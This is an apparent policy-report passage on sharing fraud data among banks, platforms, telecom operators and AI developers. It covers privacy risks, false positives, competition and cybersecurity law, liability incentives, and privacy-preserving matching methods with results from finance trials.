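Tracey Wright, who chairs Comms Council UK, said British telecom operators had lacked the confidence to share information even where it was appropriate. If she is right, clearer guidance could increase sharing without any new law. Guidance would help much less with US platforms that want to pass on whole conversations, because their main obstacle is the statute.

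### Other people's secrets in chat logs

Chat logs could show how a scam worked better than almost any other record, but they can also expose people who did nothing wrong. In the invented case, the offender's account contains weeks of the woman's messages to a man she trusted, which might mention her savings, health or family.

Other users' logs can be just as private. The Perkins Coie panel noted that people discuss medical problems and romantic relationships with chatbots, and a broad search for fraud could bring up some of these conversations. A search for the wording of a known scam message would find both offenders who had written it and people who had pasted it in to ask whether it was genuine. OpenAI estimates that there are up to three scam checks for every use in a scam. At the top of that estimate, three out of four matches could come from people trying to protect themselves.

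Removing names would not always hide who wrote a prompt. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation investigation in which the suspect told an undercover investigator about some unrelated chats, including one where he asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Investigators knew him only by an online username, so they obtained a warrant that used this prompt to specify the account. A friend or employer who had heard about an unusual question could similarly recognize its author if the prompt appeared in a shared corpus.

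Many incident records would not need to include the conversation. The developer could record that the account holder had used a chatbot to invent an adviser and write his replies, along with the dates. Researchers would then have to trust the developer's summary, but the woman's messages would stay out of the corpus.

### When a shared flag is wrong

Sharing a single account number can also harm innocent people, because offenders are rare. Imagine a group of banks with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are mule accounts. A shared flag catches 80% of the mule accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

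correct flags = 1,000 × 0.80 = 800

wrong flags = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Only 7.4% of the 10,790 flagged accounts are mule accounts, and the banks still miss 200 others. Reducing the rate of wrong flags to 0.1% would help a great deal but still leave 999 wrong flags, more than the number of correct ones.

The rates in this example are invented, but honest customers could match the warning signs in FinCEN's guidance. For example, someone buying a home might add a new payee and then make a large transfer. Relatives might open accounts with the same address and phone number. A traveler might log in from two distant countries in a week.

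A person who loses an account at one bank can usually open another, but may be unable to if the first bank shares a mistaken flag with every other bank. Without an account, it is difficult to receive wages or pay rent. If a second bank closes an account because the first one did, a third might wrongly treat the two closures as independent evidence.

The customer may have little chance to appeal. Section 314(b) protects a bank that does not tell people it has shared information about them, and the secrecy of suspicious activity reports can prevent the bank from fully explaining why it closed an account. Customers can dispute a record held by a consumer reporting agency such as Early Warning Services, but they may never learn that two banks discussed them with each other. In Britain and the EU, people can ask to see and correct their data, but companies can refuse to reveal some of it if doing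 so would hinder crime prevention.

Safeguards can limit the damage. Cifas requires strong evidence before a member files a record, and Lantern's members must investigate before they act on a signal. In 2023 the European Commission proposed that exchanging data on suspected fraud should not lead a payment firm to end a customer's contract or affect whether another firm accepted that customer. This rule would protect innocent people but might leave some mule accounts open for longer.

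### The case for sharing anyway

A bank can respond to a flag with a phone call or a delayed payment instead of closing the account. If checking each of the 10,790 flagged accounts took 15 minutes, the banks would need about 2,700 hours of staff time, or roughly one and a half years of one person's work. If each of the 800 correctly flagged accounts would otherwise have taken $24,000 from a victim, the checks could prevent up to $19.2 million in losses. Sharing too little also harms innocent people, some of whom lose their savings to accounts that another bank already suspected.

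But reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirmed 5% of the 9,990 wrong flags and the banks acted on them, about 500 innocent customers would lose their accounts. The benefits would probably justify sharing flags that trigger a quick check, but they are a weaker argument for closing accounts without telling customers how to challenge the decision.

Most fraud victims seem willing to let companies share details of their cases. Which?'s *How data sharing can protect victims and prevent fraud* reports an April 2024 survey of 1,013 people in the UK who had lost money to fraud in the previous two years. Of these, 75% were comfortable with sharing data about their scam to prevent future ones, though only 33% were "very comfortable". The question mentioned banks, online platforms and the government, but not telecom operators or AI developers. The survey did not measure how people feel about sharing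 after a bank has wrongly flagged them.

Banks are well placed to ask for consent, since most victims report to them. Only 8% of victims in the survey had told the online company where the fraud took place. When the woman in the invented case calls on day 155, her bank could ask whether it may send copies of Marsh's messages to the social platform and the AI developer. The Stored Communications Act would not prevent her from sharing messages she had received. But her consent might not cover the offender's chatbot account, so the developer could still need another legal ground before telling the bank whether its model had written the messages.

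## Competition law, liability and the incentive to share

Even when a company can lawfully share a customer's data, it may have reasons not to. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, a shared record can become evidence in a lawsuit, and the company with the most useful data may lose nothing when a scam succeeds. For signals such as account numbers, competition law is usually the smallest of these problems. The largest is probably that the company holding the data may not bear the loss, which legal protection alone does not change.

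### When sharing between competitors is illegal

Competitors can use shared information to avoid competing. If two banks tell each other what interest rate they plan to charge next month, each can raise its rate without fear that the other will undercut it, even if they never agree on a number. In February 2025 Britain's competition authority fined four banks more than £100 million in total because their traders had exchanged sensitive information about government bonds in private chat rooms.

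A list of mule accounts does not help companies set prices. The US Supreme Court considered a similar exchange in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Building contractors could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price. When the market price rose, some claimed cement for the same job from several manufacturers and so obtained more than they were entitled to. The manufacturers shared details of these contracts to catch them, and the Court held that sharing information to prevent fraud was lawful. The manufacturers also exchanged lists of customers who were behind on payments, but each decided for itself whether to give credit.

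In a 2014 joint statement, the US Department of Justice and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but not the 2014 statement. The statement concerns attacks on computer systems, so a bank that shares scam data can cite its reasoning but cannot be sure that the reasoning applies.

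Australian companies can seek more certainty in advance by asking the competition regulator, the ACCC, to authorize an arrangement that might otherwise break competition law. The ACCC can do so if the likely public benefit outweighs the harm. The authorization protects only the conduct it describes, usually for a limited period, so companies may need a new one when they add a type of data or another industry.

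The legal risk grows when companies not only exchange signals but also agree on how to respond to them. If ten banks agree to refuse an account to any customer that one of them flags, they replace ten separate decisions with a joint one, which a court could treat as a boycott. Cifas and Lantern both expect members to investigate before acting on another member's record, which also makes a boycott claim much harder to bring.

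Fraud statistics can also reveal commercial secrets. If an AI developer tells its competitors that it banned 2,000 accounts for fraud, or 0.1% of its total, they can work out that it has two million accounts. US agencies offered health care companies a way to exchange prices and costs safely under competition law. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five companies, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, so following it no longer guarantees legal safety, though old, combined totals still reveal less than current figures from each company.

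A pool of fraud data can also harm competition by excluding a competitor. If large banks own the best database of mule accounts and refuse to admit a new payment app, the app will suffer more fraud and may lose customers to those banks. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news cooperative whose rules let members block their own competitors from joining. A fraud exchange can still turn away an applicant, but it needs a reason such as the applicant's inability to keep the data secure.

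### What the 2015 US act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies firmer protection for sharing one kind of data. Section 314(b) covers only financial firms, but the 2015 act applies to private companies in general, so a bank, a telecom operator and an AI developer could all use it. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe or identify a threat to computer systems, and "defensive measures", which detect or block one.

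The main permission, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets a company share an indicator with any other company or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That phrase could matter more to an AI developer than the antitrust exemption, because if a piece of scam data counted as an indicator, the developer could argue that the Stored Communications Act no longer prevented it from sharing it with a bank. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley, calls the phrase critical to the assurance that companies needed.

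Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over sharing that follows the act's rules. Exchanging indicators also does not violate antitrust law, and governments may not use what companies share with them to penalize lawful activity. In return, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the antitrust exemption does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, prices or costs, so it does not protect companies in most of the situations where competition law is a real danger.

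### Whether a scam counts as a cyber threat

The protection depends on how the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines cybersecurity threats and indicators. A cybersecurity threat is an action a person takes with a computer system that could lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm that system or its data. An indicator can describe a method of tricking a legitimate user, but only if the trick makes the user "unwittingly enable the defeat of a security control".

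A phishing email that steals a password easily counts as an indicator. When the government issued its first guidelines in 2016, Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, gave the subject line of a targeted phishing email as an example of an indicator, according to SC Media. The scam by "Daniel Marsh" is different because the woman sent the money herself and the bank's computers worked as intended.

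The act defines security controls as protections for systems and their information, which does not obviously include protecting customers from a bad payment. A lawyer could still argue that the bank's warning screens are a security control, and that a script coaching victims to lie to bank staff is a method of defeating it. The definition of an indicator also covers "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", but this applies only if there is a cybersecurity threat.

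| Data | Is it an indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Address of a fake bank page that collects passwords | Yes | The customer unwittingly lets the offender past the login |
| Phone script for persuading someone to install remote-access software | Very likely | The offender gains unauthorized access to a computer |
| Mule account that received money from a hacked bank account | Arguable | It may help describe the attack or the harm it caused |
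| Marsh's messages | Probably not | They deceived a person without defeating a security control |
| Mule account that received the woman's payments | Probably not | She authorized the payments |
| A chatbot account that only broke the developer's consumer terms | No | The act excludes actions that solely break such terms |

The act therefore treats mule accounts differently depending on how the offender obtained the money. A bank may not know which kind it has found until it speaks to the victim, and by then the money could be gone. The same account could also be both kinds, since a mule can receive money from a hacked account one day and from Marsh's victim the next.

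Updating the act for AI would not necessarily help. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI and that Congress could expand the definitions. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, thinks the existing wording could cover much of what AI requires. He still favors adding threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. That change would protect AI developers' own systems. To cover Marsh, Congress would have to add fraud against people who use a system exactly as its owner intended.

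### Two lapses and the fight over renewal

Even companies whose data clearly qualify cannot count on the act staying in force. It expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12 and extended it to January 30, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). It lapsed again for four days until President Trump signed a retroactive extension on February 3. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reports that another short-term package moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11.

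Few lawmakers object to the act itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a long extension has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is blocking it. Paul wants an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the act through fiscal 2035. Peters accuses Paul of confusing the act with the federal cybersecurity agency. Both are abbreviated CISA, and the agency's past work on online disinformation angered Paul.

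Supporters have tried to bypass the committee by using the annual defense bill. The House version includes a ten-year extension but the Senate version does not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Thirty-five business groups, including technology and telecom groups, asked the negotiators on November 1 to keep the House's extension. They argued that AI now finds and exploits software flaws so quickly that defenders need legal certainty to share information in time.

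The outcome was still open on December 7, four days before the deadline. Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, reports that Senate leaders were preparing a large package that could combine government funding with the defense bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. Either plan could include another short extension of the act, because earlier extensions were part of funding laws. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, describes proposals to extend funding into February or March. A matching extension of the act would give companies only a few more months.

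The lapses provide some evidence of how much the protection matters. Mayer Brown (2025) warned that sharing might suffer without it, and the Congressional Research Service said that private exchange and the market for some security services could collapse. But Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. The first lapse lasted six weeks and the second only days, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the act. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the act expired permanently, but it does suggest that companies with established relationships do not stop sharing as soon as the law becomes uncertain.

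### A federal council without the old legal shield

Another US arrangement returned in 2026 with less protection than companies wanted. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), through which officials had, since 2006, met companies that run essential services. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which the department created through a notice due for publication on July 1, 2026.

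The new body can form councils that cover several industries, so banks and telecom operators could meet in one. Like CIPAC, it is exempt from the federal law that opens advisory committees to the public. But Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections, which had made companies more confident about sharing information. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says that industry valued these protections most, and that they let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure.

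It is unclear how much legal protection CIPAC gave companies. An opinion article in CyberScoop notes that Congress never wrote CIPAC into law and only allowed the department to set up committees exempt from the open-meetings rules. A department cannot normally grant immunity from antitrust law in a committee's charter. Companies may have lost reassurance more than a legal defense, although reassurance matters if their lawyers decide who attends meetings. Several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government after CIPAC closed.

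The founding notice also leaves many practical details for later, including rules on meetings, ethics and record-keeping. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official, notes that the agency must approve councils, their leaders and their members, whereas industry councils under CIPAC largely governed themselves. The new councils deal with infrastructure security, so a consumer scam like Marsh's would probably be outside their main work even with a liability shield.

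### Who loses money and who has the data

In the United States, the woman in the invented case would probably bear most of her $24,000 loss, because the federal right to a refund covers unauthorized transfers and she approved hers. Since October 2024, Britain has required the firms that send and receive such a payment to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, and to split the cost equally. British banks therefore have a financial reason to want data from platforms. Neither country automatically charges any of the loss to the platform that ran the advertisement or the developer whose chatbot wrote the messages.

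Platforms can earn money from scams because offenders pay for advertisements. In November 2025 Reuters reported that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. Even a much smaller share would give a platform mixed incentives, though it also loses users and legitimate advertisers if people stop trusting what they see.

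A platform may not share useful signals when most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose it spends $20 on staff time and legal review to send a bank one signal, and each signal prevents an average of $200 in losses. The platform gains only $2, perhaps because users trust it a little more. Each signal therefore costs the platform $18 overall, although it would leave everyone together $182 better off. The platform would have a reason to share if it had to pay more than 9% of the losses. If it had to pay a quarter, for example, each signal would save it a further $50.

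Banks have asked for something like this. UK Finance has long argued that technology companies should contribute to the cost of fraud that begins on their services. When Meta announced its exchange with British banks in 2024, the financial technology company Revolut objected that data sharing was not enough, because platforms that pay no refunds have little incentive to act. UK Finance and Revolut both have an interest in making platforms pay, since any amount platforms paid would reduce what banks and payment firms owe.

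### How a shared record can become evidence

A financial institution can be in a weaker legal position if it knows about a fraud. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a company had sent about $559,000 to a scammer's account at a credit union. The credit union's software had produced warnings that the name on the payments did not match the name on the account, but staff did not review them. A US appeals court ruled for the credit union because it did not have actual knowledge of the mismatch. If staff had read the warnings, the credit union might have been in a weaker legal position.

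Sharing creates more evidence of this kind. In the invented case, the messaging app told the AI developer about Marsh on day 60, and the developer banned his account on day 90. If an incident record included both dates, the woman's lawyer could ask what the developer did in the 30 days between them. The developer might have a good answer, such as a long queue of more urgent cases, but it could avoid the question by not keeping or sharing such a precise record.

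The 2015 act deals with part of this problem for cyber threats. Under the U.S. Code, the act creates no duty to share an indicator, or to warn anyone or act after receiving one. A similar rule for fraud signals would make companies less afraid to receive them, but it would also make it easier for a bank to ignore warnings about a mule account.

### Taking data without giving any

Even with full legal protection, a company may prefer to receive signals and contribute none. A contributor pays staff to check its data, while other companies get most of the benefit. The Aspen Institute heard of firms that joined US exchanges and then shared nothing. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service notes that the US government's system for exchanging cyber threat indicators mainly distributes indicators from government agencies, although the 2015 act protects companies that contribute.

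The 2015 act bars the federal government from making a company's access to indicators depend on whether it supplies any, even to encourage sharing. Congress wanted the program to be voluntary, and the rule prevents officials from using access to pressure companies. Private exchanges can still set such conditions in their contracts.

A private exchange that required every member to submit 1,000 signals a month would probably receive many poor ones. A small bank might not have 1,000, and excluding it could raise the competition problem described earlier. The exchange could instead require members to investigate the signals they receive and report whether each was correct. Small members could meet that condition, and the results would improve the data for everyone.

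Banks may also be wary of sharing confirmed fraud cases because the cases are valuable for training fraud-detection software, and AI developers sell products to banks and their competitors. A bank that contributed thousands of cases might later buy a product that its own data had improved. Contracts can limit this risk by restricting the data to safety work. The 2015 act sets a precedent by requiring recipients to obey the sharing company's lawful restrictions and by preserving trade secret protection for shared information. But a bank would find it hard to check what data a developer had used to train a model.

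### Four ways to increase sharing

Governments could leave sharing voluntary. The best argument for this is that companies share more detail with partners they trust, and can change what they exchange as offenders change tactics. Stop Scams UK moved from a "negligible" first trial to 26 active members without a law requiring it. The main weakness is that companies decide whether to take part according to their own costs. The platform in the example above would stay out, or join and contribute little, however much money its data could save.

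A second policy is to protect companies that share, as the 2015 act does. Congress could write a similar safe harbor for fraud signals, covering banks, telecom operators, platforms and AI developers. This would cost little and would remove an obstacle, especially for developers that are unsure whether they may disclose an account number from a prompt. But the government's indicator system suggests that protection alone does not make companies contribute. The safe harbor could also take away an innocent customer's right to sue. A wrong indicator in cybersecurity usually blocks a web address, but a wrong fraud flag can lead a bank to close someone's account. A fair version would protect companies when they share signals but not when they close accounts, and would require a way to appeal.

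Mandatory sharing deals more directly with companies that receive data without sharing their own. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require some companies, such as cloud providers or financial institutions, to share cyber threat information. A 2022 US law already provides for mandatory reports of serious cyber incidents, but those reports go only from companies to the government, while blocking a payment requires a fast exchange between companies. Australia's framework will offer a test of mandatory sharing for scams from 2027.

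Companies that face penalties for sharing too little may send too much. Amazon's million mistaken reports of child abuse material show how a reporting duty combined with a loose threshold can overwhelm the recipient. A narrower duty would be safer, like the one that requires phone companies to answer a specific question about a specific call within 24 hours. Platforms could have a similar duty when a bank asks about an advertiser whom a victim has identified. A mandate would still need a safe harbor, or companies would have to choose between breaking the sharing law and risking a lawsuit from a customer.

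Making platforms pay for losses would change their incentives most. They would then have reason to choose whatever prevented the most fraud for the money, whether that was sharing data, checking advertisers or removing more scams. The EU's provisional agreement of November 2025 on payment services takes a limited step in this direction. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate payment firms that had refunded victims.

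That rule would give banks a reason to report scams quickly, but it might do little in the invented case. The woman had already joined Marsh's group by the time the social platform removed his advertisement after user complaints. Liability that begins only when a platform knows about a scam can also discourage it from looking. Holding platforms liable whether or not they knew would remove that problem but could lead them to reject honest advertisers, especially small ones without a record. In the United States, Congress would probably have to change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from most claims over what other people post.

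It would be harder to make AI developers pay. The chatbot Marsh used wrote most of his messages, but a court would have to decide how much of the $24,000 he would have taken anyway with a stock script. Uplift is difficult to measure for the same reason. Making developers liable for fraud on their hosted services might also push offenders toward open-weight models, where no company has the prompts to share.

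## How records could be matched and pooled without exposing customers

Companies could avoid some of these legal and commercial risks by comparing records without handing over their customer files. Several methods allow this, and central banks and payment networks have tested some of them, mostly on artificial data. The methods are of little use if companies describe the same scam in different terms, so companies would first have to agree on what a record contains.

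### The fields of a shared record

A useful incident record needs at least seven fields: the stage of the scam, how the company established that the offender used AI and how sure it is, the type of model, the channel, the loss, the dates, and who confirmed the facts. It does not need the victim's name. In the invented case, three companies could each fill in part of the record:

| Field | AI developer | Messaging app | Victim's bank | Combined record |
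|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Invented adviser, posts, replies | Group chat | Payments | All of these |
| Evidence of AI use | Prompts and replies; confirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed by developer |
| Type of model | Commercial chatbot, text only | Unknown | Unknown | Commercial chatbot, text only |
| Channel | Unknown | Messaging app | Bank transfer | Messaging app, bank transfer |
| Loss | Unknown | Unknown | $24,000 in five payments | $24,000 in five payments |
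| Dates | Days 1 to 90 | Days 11 to 60 | Days 35 to 155 | Days 1 to 155 |
| Confirmed by | Investigators, from logs | Moderators, after a user's report | Fraud team, from payments and the victim's statement | A named source for each fact |

The combined record still omits the advertisement and the text message, because neither the social platform nor the telecom operator contributed.

"Unknown" has to be a separate answer from "no". Suppose a corpus has 100 records, of which ten confirm that the offender used AI, five confirm that the offender did not, and 85 are unknown. Counting the unknowns as "no" puts the share of AI-assisted scams at 10%. Leaving them out puts it at 67%. Neither figure is reliable, and a researcher can tell that if the records show the 85 unknowns.

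Someone also has to establish that the three partial records describe the same scam. The messaging app passed its lead to the developer, so those two could use a common case number. The bank doesn't have that case number, but the woman can give it the phone number behind "Daniel Marsh", which the messaging app also has. The companies could link all three records if the bank and the app had a safe way to compare phone numbers.

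US payment firms do not yet agree on what much simpler data means. X9, a committee that sets standards for the financial industry, has started a forum to address this, according to PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026). For AI security incidents, Gekker and colleagues consider a shared classification a prerequisite for nearly all other work on sharing. They would rather extend existing formats such as STIX than invent new ones. But their suggested extensions describe attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, so someone else would have to write the fields for fraud.

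### Why hashing does not hide a phone number

A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string of characters. The same phone number always produces the same string, and there is no practical way to run the function backward. Two companies could therefore hash their lists of phone numbers and compare the strings, apparently without revealing the numbers.

The trouble is that there are too few phone numbers. Anyone who receives the hashed list can hash every possible number and see which strings match:

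10,000,000,000 ten-digit numbers ÷ 1,000,000,000 guesses per second = 10 seconds

A deliberately slow hash function offers limited protection. If each guess took a tenth of a second, one processor would need about 32 years to try every number, but 10,000 rented processors would need only 28 hours. Adding different random characters to each number before hashing it, as websites do with passwords, would stop this attack but also prevent matching, because the same number would produce different strings at the two companies.

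The companies could instead mix one secret key into every number. Outsiders without the key could no longer test their guesses, but any member with it still could. IT Finanzmagazin's *Föderierter Signalaustausch* (2026) describes a proposed fraud exchange in which companies keep their data locally and send hashed identifiers to a common hub. How well such a design protects customers depends largely on whether the hash uses a key and who holds it.

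### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. One of the simplest methods uses powers and remainders, and an example with small numbers in place of phone numbers can show how it works.

Suppose the bank's list is 4, 7, 9 and 15, and the messaging app's list is 5, 7, 12, 15 and 18. The bank chooses 3 as its secret number and the app chooses 5. After each calculation, they divide the result by 23 and keep only the remainder.

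1. The bank raises each of its numbers to the power of 3. For example, 7³ is 343, which leaves a remainder of 21. It sends the app the results: 18, 21, 16, 17.
2. The app raises these to the power of 5 and returns them in the same order: 3, 14, 6, 21.
3. The app raises its own numbers to the power of 5, shuffles the results and sends them to the bank: 18, 3, 20, 7, 17.
4. The bank raises these to the power of 3, which gives 13, 4, 19, 21, 14.
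5. The bank looks for results that appear in both step 2 and step 4, and finds 14 and 21. In step 2 they were in second and fourth place, so the shared numbers are 7 and 15.

This works because the order of the powers makes no difference. Both (7³)⁵ and (7⁵)³ equal 7¹⁵. The bank sees the app's other three numbers only after the app has applied its secret, so it cannot tell that they are 5, 12 and 18. With numbers this small, the bank could guess the secret, so real systems use numbers large enough to make guessing impractical.

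Unlike a plain hash, this method does not let the bank test ten billion guesses on its own computers, because each guess requires the app's secret. The bank could still cheat by entering numbers it has never seen. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) warns that a dishonest participant could enter every possible value if the possible values can be listed, and proposes a way to verify each participant's list first. Limiting the length of the lists would also help. A company that could enter only 100,000 numbers at a time would need 100,000 runs to cover all ten billion.

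Even when both companies are honest, each learns roughly how long the other's list is, and the bank learns which of its numbers the app has flagged. The calculations also take more computing power than comparing hashes. Both companies have to write numbers in the same format, because a number with a country code at one company and without it at the other will not match.

The method also cannot match records that have no detail in common. If the bank's and the AI developer's records have none, the two companies would have to go through the messaging app.

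Ten companies that compared lists in pairs would need 45 comparisons. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a version of private set intersection for larger groups, which reveals an entry only if enough members have it. It is intended for Canadian research and education institutions, which look for attacks on several of them at once. At present, 106 institutions send their network logs unencrypted to a central body. If companies used this method for fraud, a threshold of three could reveal a phone number that three companies had flagged and hide one that a single company had flagged by mistake.

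Researchers might need only a count of the matching entries, and *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) uses versions of the technique that reveal nothing else. Suppose an AI developer has banned 2,000 accounts for fraud, and the phone numbers behind 120 of them appear in banks' confirmed cases. The count would link at least 6% of the bans to a confirmed fraud without identifying anyone. But a company could find out whether a particular phone number matches by adding it, repeating the comparison and seeing whether the count rose, so the organizers would have to limit repeated runs.

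### Federated learning

Banks often want a better fraud detector rather than a list of matches. Federated learning lets them train one together without moving their transactions. A central server sends each bank the same model. Each bank trains it on its own transactions and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers, or weights. The server averages these changes, giving larger banks more influence, and sends out the updated model for another round.

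Suppose a bank with 100,000 transactions sets the weight for "payment to a new payee" at 0.6, and a bank with 300,000 transactions sets it at 0.2. The average, weighted by number of transactions, is 0.3. A real model can have millions of weights and go through many rounds.

The changes can reveal something about the data behind them. *Project Aurora*, a test of these methods by the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warns that an attacker might reconstruct some of the original data from them. Encrypting the changes so that the server sees only their total would reduce this risk but require more computing. The banks also have to record their data in compatible ways, and a bank that mislabels its cases can make the model worse for everyone.

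Federated learning does not show how money moves from one bank to another. In the invented case, the woman's bank would train on a customer paying someone new, and the mule's bank on an account that emptied within the hour, but the server would receive nothing showing that both involved the same $500. An AI developer could not easily take part, because chat logs and payments have few fields in common. Some versions can combine different kinds of data about the same people, but the companies must first match those people, perhaps through private set intersection. Federated learning also produces only a detector, so researchers would still have no shared records to study.

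### A trusted holder

The companies could instead send their records to an organization they all trust. It would link the records, remove the names and numbers, and let approved researchers study the rest. It could also correct a mistyped phone number, merge duplicates and ask a bank about a missing loss figure, which would be difficult if it could not read the data.

The drawback is that the holder sees everything. Aurora's report calls such a pool a potential "honeypot" that could attract criminals, dishonest insiders and hostile governments. Gekker and colleagues recommend treating a sharing system as a high-value asset, because a breach could increase the risks the system was meant to reduce. To limit the damage, one organization could hold the phone and account numbers and another the descriptions of the scams, with only a record number in common. A thief would then have to break into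 both to get the complete records. The holder also needs money for security, staff and audits, and clear legal authority to receive the data.

Singapore is testing this approach with real data. In May 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, announced a trial with five banks, the police and the government's technology agency, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fintech News Singapore reports that the data are past transactions, including bank account numbers. MLex's *Singapore central bank pilots cross-bank AI to detect scams earlier* (2026) describes the protections as hashing and strict access controls. Combining the two is more sensible than relying on hashing alone.

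MAS will delete all the data when the project ends, according to the compliance publication GRIP. This protects customers, but a shared incident corpus would have to keep some data for years so that researchers could compare one year with the next and check each other's results.

### Adding noise to published counts

Even totals can reveal information about one person. Suppose a corpus reports 40 victims in a small town in June, along with their total losses. If one victim then withdraws her record and the totals are corrected, anyone who knows she withdrew can subtract the new loss total from the old one to learn how much she lost.

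Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random amount to each published figure. The amount depends on a number called epsilon (ε), and smaller values mean more noise and more privacy. For any possible published result, the method guarantees that:

probability with her record ≤ e^ε × probability without her record

The same must hold with the two probabilities reversed. If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including her record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. Someone who reads the published figure therefore learns very little about whether she is in the data.

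With a common form of noise and an ε of 0.5, a published count would be within six of the true count 95% of the time. An error of six hardly matters in a count as large as the FBI's 22,364 AI-related complaints, where mislabeled complaints are a much bigger problem. But if there were only three scams with cloned voices, an error of that size could make the published count useless.

Totals of money lost need more noise because one person can lose a lot. If the corpus counted at most $100,000 per victim, the published total could easily be $600,000 too high or too low. An error of that size would be negligible for a whole country but not for a small town.

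Each additional published figure weakens the protection. Ten tables about the same people, each with an ε of 0.5, could have a combined ε of 5, which would let one person's record make a result up to e^5, or about 148, times as likely. The organizers therefore have to decide in advance how many figures to publish. They also have to remove duplicate records before calculating the figures, since a victim with three records has weaker protection than the formula suggests.

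### Results from trials in finance

Most of the measured gains come from artificial data, and they depend heavily on what the researchers used for comparison:

| Trial | Data | Compared with | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS Innovation Hub, Aurora (2023) | Artificial payments | Each bank alone, using fixed rules | Two to three times as many money launderers found |
| Swift (2025) | Ten million artificial transactions | A model trained on one bank's data | Twice as effective on known frauds |
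| BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025) | 308 million artificial transactions | Banks working alone | 12% more illicit accounts found |
| MAS (2026) | Real transactions from five banks | Not yet published | Not yet published |

The Aurora team first tried to protect all the data with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted. The encrypted transactions were too large to process, even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. The team then encrypted only the identifying details and added noise to the rest. With that protection, analysis of a central pool covering several countries found about 75% of the money launderers, and analysis of a pool covering one country found about 60%. Federated learning without any pool found slightly under 70%.

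Part of Aurora's gain came from replacing fixed rules with machine learning, which banks could do without sharing anything. Machine learning at single banks cut false alarms by about 40%, and federated learning without a pool also cut them by 40%. The pool covering several countries cut them by 80%. The experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that federated learning cut false alarms little more than each bank could have alone.

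Hertha, which the BIS Innovation Hub ran with the Bank of England, is probably a better guide to what sharing adds. It simulated a year of payments among 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, including 2,000 money laundering schemes. The operator of a payment system sees transfers between all the banks but knows less about each customer. Alone, it found 39% of the illicit accounts, while the banks found 44%. When the banks also used the operator's findings, they found 12% more illicit accounts, which raised their share to about 49%. For types of scheme that were new to the models, the improvement was 26%.

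The combined system would still flag many innocent customers. About 1% of the accounts in the training data were illicit, and each model flagged 1% of accounts. If the share was the same in the test, about 18,000 accounts were illicit and the system flagged 18,000, but only about 8,900 of those it flagged were illicit, so roughly half the flags were wrong. That is far better than choosing accounts at random, but not accurate enough to justify closing flagged accounts automatically.

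Hertha also found that models trained on confirmed past cases performed much better than models that only looked for unusual activity. Banks would have to keep telling the operator which flags were correct, so even a system that uses very little personal data depends on someone investigating cases.

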